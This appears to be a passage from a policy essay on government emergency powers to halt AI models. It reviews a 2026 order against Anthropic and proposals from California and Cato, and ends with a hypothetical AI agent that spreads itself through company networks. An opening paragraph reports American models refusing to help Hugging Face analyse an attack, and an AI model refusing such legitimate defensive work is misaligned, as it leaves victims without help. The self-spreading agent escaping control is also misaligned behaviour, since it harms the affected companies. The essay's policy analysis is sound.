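The break-in also supports one of AI Village's objections to the June order. Hugging Face needed an AI model to analyse the attack, but the leading American models refused to process the data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Shutting off a capable model during a cyberattack may take it away from the victims as well as the attackers, so officials should first find out who is using it for defence.

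### How the June order compares with the warning signs

The June order showed almost every sign that using a power will put it at risk. It went far beyond the is-informed letters that Commerce had regularly sent about exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. Just Security called its breadth unprecedented. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, but Congress had not yet enacted it, and Commerce was acting as if it already had that authority.

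Officials could not or would not show their evidence to the public, and that is the weakness that matters most for keeping a power. The people the order harmed were well organised. Security experts published their letter within two days, and the first lawsuit came within two weeks, much sooner than Congress could have acted.

Officials also explained poorly why they had singled out one company. Other public models could apparently do the same things, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict them. Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown the company out. In the California case, Lin treated officials' public remarks as evidence of unlawful retaliation. A judge reviewing the June order might have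 treated Hegseth's remark the same way.

The main point in the order's favour is that it lasted only eighteen days, which is long enough to anger customers but perhaps too short to build a campaign in Congress. Officials lifted it a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so the government could argue that the case was moot. Lifting it also spared Commerce from defending its reading of "release" for many months while Anthropic's lost revenue grew.

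The order gives later officials a modest legal benefit, because they can now cite an earlier use of the statute against an AI model. But the Supreme Court gave little weight to President Nixon's brief import surcharge when it ruled on the IEEPA tariffs, so a short suspension that ended in negotiation would do little to justify an indefinite one.

It also left unsettled how often officials should use the power. Hoefer describes two tests they could apply. They could restrict a model only if it lets an attacker do something that existing tools cannot, which would keep orders rare, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, which could cover nearly every advanced one. He thinks there is a serious argument for the broader test, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and the test is easier to apply because officials need not know what every other model can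 do. But if each use carries some risk of losing the power, officials who adopt the broader test will probably lose it sooner. They would also have to explain why they had left so many similar models alone.

### What the actions provoked

Most of the proposals that followed would give the government more power over AI. The clearest example is the House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It would apply to systems that the department considers capable of "catastrophic harm", and its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). Officials had apparently issued no order in that incident. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, called for compulsory safety testing and disclosure of incidents after the same attack. Lawmakers in California also have a shutdown proposal.

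In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, the Associated Press reported. The accord promises internal controls and outside audits but gives officials no power to order anything. It might weaken the demand for legislation if members of Congress conclude that the companies are already dealing with the problem.

Even Anthropic, the company subject to the June order, said that day that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It did not ask Congress to abolish the power behind the order. Rozenshtein also wanted Congress to write proper standards. Both objected to how officials had acted, like the members of Congress who restricted the Treasury's fund after Mexico but left it in place.

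A law that gives officials a new power over AI could therefore restrict one they already have. Congress might create a shutdown power with published criteria and a right to reply, and forbid Commerce from using is-informed letters for the same purpose. The new power would have a much firmer legal basis, but the government might lose the ability to act within hours. In the bank rescue law of 2008, Congress likewise granted a new power and restricted an existing one.

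Lin's ruling on section 3252 is the clearest limit on emergency powers so far. The House bill that would narrow the Defense Production Act was approved by a committee two months before the June order, so it cannot be a reaction to that order.

It is too early to say that AI will escape the backlash that followed COVID-19, because lawmakers also readily granted powers and money at the start of the pandemic. Britain's Parliament passed sweeping emergency powers in March 2020, and Congress funded the Federal Reserve's emergency lending that spring. Congress restricted that lending about nine months later, Pennsylvania's voters limited their governor's emergency powers after 14 months, and the Supreme Court ended the eviction ban in August 2021. The limits on the Treasury after the Mexico rescue took almost ten months. At the end of November 2026, fewer than six months had passed since the June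 order, and the ten-month mark falls in April 2027, when a new Congress will be in session. We would expect demand for more power at this stage whether or not a backlash is coming.

AI might turn out differently. Pandemic rules kept most people from work, school or their families for months. The June order cut customers off from two products for less than three weeks, and they could still use Anthropic's other models. COVID-19 also became less frightening over time, which weakened the case for emergency rules. AI systems are becoming more capable, so new incidents may keep reminding lawmakers why they wanted the powers.

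Officials have not yet imposed anything like a lockdown on AI. An order that kept a widely used model from offices and hospitals for months would give far more people a grievance, and it could cause a backlash even among lawmakers who now want shutdown powers. The present support may not last, and officials planning for the next few years would be unwise to count on it after an order much longer or broader than the one in June.

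## How to act so that the power survives

An official usually has options between shutting a model off for everyone and doing nothing. She can ask the developer to block one customer, order it to disable a single feature, or limit the model to organisations she trusts. The Commerce Department took such a step in June, when it let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the order. Milder steps can stop some of the harm while giving fewer people a reason to attack the power.

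No government has tried the whole sequence of steps below in an AI incident, so the evidence for it is indirect. It comes mainly from the limits that lawmakers and voters imposed after they disliked how officials had used a power. After the Mexican loans, Congress demanded written certifications and a say over large, long-term loans. Pennsylvania's voters demanded an end date for emergency declarations. If officials offer such limits first, lawmakers have less to impose later.

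### Two proposals from autumn 2026

Kevin Frazier, in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, wants legislatures to limit emergency powers over AI before anyone uses them. He focuses on state governors, whose emergency laws often cover any "man-made" disaster. Under his proposal, a governor could declare an AI emergency only on objective, verifiable findings, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the developer that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature ratified it within a short period, such as 14 days. It would also expire on a fixed date, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislatures would list the tools that governors may use against AI and leave out the most sweeping ones.

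In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report proposing a new power for California to shut down dangerous AI models. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts, according to the official announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how the power would work, relaying an account by the Turkish news agency Anadolu. State officials could order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive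 measure that would remove the threat, and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

The report has no legal force, and California officials do not have this power today. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with them. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode supporting the plan, Wiblin says a law passed next year would normally take effect only in January 2028. A two-thirds majority in both houses could make it effective on signature. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority, but would take effect about three months after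 the session ended. Wiblin also expects developers to challenge the shutdown power in court on due process grounds, arguing that it denies them a fair procedure.

Frazier relies mainly on the legislature to check the official, and California's plan relies on the courts. A court can hear an urgent case within days, but a legislature may not be sitting. If Newsom had issued an order under a 14-day limit on 18 November, the day he released the report, it would have lapsed on 2 December, five days before legislators were due back, unless he had called a special session. On the other hand, lawmakers who vote for an order share responsibility for it, which makes it harder for them to punish the official later.

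California's plan would also settle part of the dilemma by law. The state currently defines a catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of theft or damage. If that definition applied to the new power, officials could not use the power in most early incidents, so they could not lose it by using it then. They would have to handle those incidents with requests and older powers, unless a small incident suggested that people were losing control of a system.

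### Asking the developer to act

Officials should ask developers to stop before ordering them to, because asking puts the emergency power at the least risk and developers sometimes stop without an order. Grande (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards. Under California's plan, the state would step in only when a company failed to contain the danger itself.

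A request to the developer can use up the hours in which an order would have worked. The developer may dispute the danger or wait for advice from its lawyers. An official should therefore have an order ready to sign before she sends the request, which should be in writing and set a deadline. If she suspects that someone inside the company is stealing the model's weights, she may have to skip the request, because it could warn the thief.

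A written request also protects her later. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials gave Anthropic a fair chance to fix the fault before the June order, and a dated letter would have shown whether they did.

### Choosing the narrowest order that would work

If the developer refuses or cannot cope, the official should order it to stop only as much of its service as is needed to end the danger. California's plan would make developers prepare several kinds of stop, including pausing training, disabling AI agents and restricting access, according to *California Moves to Take the AI Off Switch from Companies*, an Arabic-language article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. Developers would work out these procedures with the cloud providers that run their servers, and would treat a complete shutdown as a last resort.

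A narrow order harms fewer customers and is easier to defend as a modest step beyond earlier uses of the power. Victims may also need a model to analyse the attack, as Hugging Face did in July, and a narrow order can leave one available to them.

But a narrow order may fail. Criminals who lose one account can open another. The official then needs a wider order, and the criminals have already had time and a warning. She also depends on the controls the company has built. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules on AI safety, advises companies to consider ways to suspend or disable a system's autonomous functions. Without such a control, a limited order can become a general one, as the June order did.

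An official should base her first order on how fast the harm is spreading. Against a slow fraud campaign, she can try a narrow order and widen it if it fails. If the number of victims is doubling every hour, she may do better to order a complete shutdown for a day and then restore the parts of the service that prove harmless. California's rule would allow this, because it calls for the least restrictive measure that is still strong enough to remove the threat.

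### Recording the evidence and having outsiders check it

Before signing an emergency order, an official should write down what she knows, how she knows it, and why milder steps would not be enough. Even rough notes made before the order are better evidence of her reasons than a polished memorandum written afterwards. The Pentagon wrote its memorandum on Anthropic only after it had started to act.

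Outside experts should then examine the evidence. Frazier thinks a company's internal warning should not be enough on its own to justify emergency powers. But in the first hours of an incident, the developer may be the only one able to see what its system is doing, and a strict rule would stop an official from acting on the developer's warning. Frazier also writes that his reforms would not prevent a governor from responding in those hours. The two positions are compatible only if the independent check can come after the first response. One solution is to let the governor issue an order on provisional evidence but require an outside finding to extend it beyond, say, three days.

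Independent experts may be hard to find because many evaluators depend on the companies they test. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign evaluators to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. But evaluators who depend on the government for work may want to please it. An official could reduce both pressures by choosing two evaluators before any incident, paying them regardless of what they find, and checking that neither works for the developer.

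### Telling lawmakers and the public

The official should tell lawmakers about an order on the day she issues it, before they hear the developer's version. She should brief more than the party leaders, since their written support for the Mexican loans did not prevent the rider. It is at least as important to brief the members who write her agency's budget and the statute behind the order. A wider briefing is more likely to leak, so she should leave out details of any weakness the developer has not yet fixed.

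An official can tell lawmakers about an emergency order without asking them to approve it. Acting after they refused would put the power at more risk than not asking, so she should ask for a vote only if the law requires one or she is prepared to accept a refusal. If the law had required Congress to ratify orders within 14 days, Commerce would have had to win a vote to continue the June order, which lasted 18 days, or lift it four days sooner.

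She should also publish her reasons, which officials never properly did for the June order. A short public notice can give the legal basis, the kind of harm, the services affected and the conditions for lifting the order. It should explain why the order does not cover similar models from other developers. If she cannot explain this well, she should reconsider the order before issuing it.

Publishing all the evidence could show attackers how to exploit a weakness that hasn't been repaired. The official can give the full evidence to the court, the outside experts and lawmakers with security clearance, and set a date for publishing whatever she withholds from the public. The developer needs enough written detail to repair the fault and answer the order.

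### Ending the order and reviewing it

With an end date, the official has to decide again once she has better evidence, and customers know how long they must manage without the service. She should base the date on how long the repair is likely to take. The disadvantage is that criminals can wait for the date to pass. She may have to renew the order if the repair is late, but Frazier's demand for new evidence each time would discourage automatic renewals.

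If the danger ends sooner, the official should lift the order sooner. That reduces the developer's losses and may make a lawsuit moot. But she might lift it too early, and people who have regained access to the model may resist losing it again, as many Americans resisted mask rules after the break from masks that Rochelle Walensky had proposed.

Denmark managed the return more easily. In November 2021 it brought back some of the COVID-19 restrictions it had lifted about two months earlier, so a government can give up emergency measures and still restore them. We cannot tell from this alone whether the break made people more willing to comply. Restoring measures is probably easier for a government that the public trusts, so Denmark's experience may not apply in countries where emergency rules have become a partisan issue. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a second order against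 one developer would depend more on a judge's patience than on the public's.

An official who lifts an AI order can make it easier to restore by publishing the conditions under which she would reimpose it. If she says she will act again when the same attack reappears, a second order will look less like a change of mind, and the developer will know what it has to prevent.

A published review may be an official's only chance to show what a successful order prevented, since the public will mostly have noticed the outage. California would have its emergency services office investigate, but an outside reviewer would be more convincing because that office belongs to the same state government that would issue the order. Critics will quote any mistakes the review finds, but a mistake that officials admit probably does less damage than one a journalist uncovers. Officials should also be careful about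 claiming success, given the trouble the UK Covid-19 Inquiry had over its estimate of avoidable deaths.

### Deciding in advance when restraint ends

These steps could take so long that the official never acts. To guard against that, she can write down before any incident which events would make her use her emergency powers. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set clear procedures for escalating their response and practise them regularly. Governments need the same preparation. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that officials must know who has the authority to act and whether anyone has tested the shutdown.

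Good triggers are events that officials can observe while there is still time to act. Fifty deaths or $1 billion of damage would be a poor trigger, because the harm would already have happened. Better triggers would be an agent operating in networks whose owners never authorised it, an attempt to copy a model's weights to outside servers, or a developer's failure to stop an attack within six hours.

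The official also has to hear about the event in time. California's plan would shorten the deadline for reporting most critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. An attack that doubles every six hours would grow 256-fold in that time. The plan would keep the state's 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent catastrophic risks, but the same attack would still grow 16-fold in 24 hours. She will need direct contact with developers and security firms, as well as the formal reports.

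The plan should name one person to decide and a deputy to take over if that person does not answer within an hour. A committee could advise them, but requiring every member to agree would let the most cautious member block an order. When an incident meets a trigger, the person in charge should either issue an order or explain in writing why not, so that someone is accountable for inaction.

Officials should set a date for reviewing the triggers and not change them during an incident. Otherwise they may keep raising the thresholds as incidents get worse. Attackers who learn the exact thresholds can stay just below them, so officials may want to publish the kinds of event that count as triggers but keep the thresholds secret. The triggers will also miss some dangers that nobody expected, and officials should remain free to act on those.

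### A hypothetical incident

Suppose a state has enacted California's proposal. One morning, security firms report that an AI agent is breaking into company networks and installing copies of itself. The copies run on the victims' computers, but a commercial model on its developer's servers makes every decision. The agent has reached 12 companies, and the number is doubling every six hours. Under her written plan, the official will act if the agent reaches a hospital, or if the developer fails to stop it within six hours of her request.

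| Time | Companies reached | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | 12 | She asks the developer in writing to stop the agent by 3 p.m. and has an order drafted |
| Tuesday, noon | 17 | The developer closes the accounts the agent is using, and the agent switches to passwords stolen from other customers |
| Tuesday, 3 p.m. | 24, including a hospital | She issues a 72-hour order |
| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | 26 | New break-ins have stopped, so she does not widen the order |
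| Thursday, 5 p.m. | 26 | She lifts the order after 50 hours |

By 3 p.m. the incident has met both of her triggers. She can also argue that it meets the legal test, because nobody controls the agent and at this rate it would reach about 6,000 companies in two more days. Closing accounts has already failed. A complete shutdown would probably work, but it would also cut off the hospital's own security staff from the model. She orders the developer to disable the feature that lets the model operate other software. Customers can still ask it questions, and security teams that the developer has verified keep full access.

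She accepts that this order may fail. If the break-ins are continuing at 9 p.m., she will order a complete shutdown. At its current rate of spread, the agent will have reached another 24 companies by then. If the number of companies it had reached were doubling every hour, the same wait would let it reach more than 1,500, and she should order the complete shutdown at 3 p.m.

That evening she briefs legislators from both parties and publishes a one-page notice that leaves out how the agent steals passwords. On Wednesday the developer asks a judge to suspend the order, and she submits the notes she made before signing it. Two outside evaluators examine the developer's records and confirm that the agent depended on the disabled feature. By Thursday afternoon the developer has reset the stolen passwords and installed a filter, which the evaluators test. She lifts the order 22 hours early and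 says she will restore it if the agent gets past the filter. She also commissions a review from someone outside the state government and promises to publish it within 60 days.

The plan would fail if the agent ran on a copy of a model that its developer could not switch off. In that case, the official should not risk losing the power by issuing an order to the developer that would not stop the agent. She would instead have to ask cloud companies to find and remove the copies, and help victims disconnect infected machines. Al Bayan reports that California's plan acknowledges how hard it is to disable models already running on independent servers.
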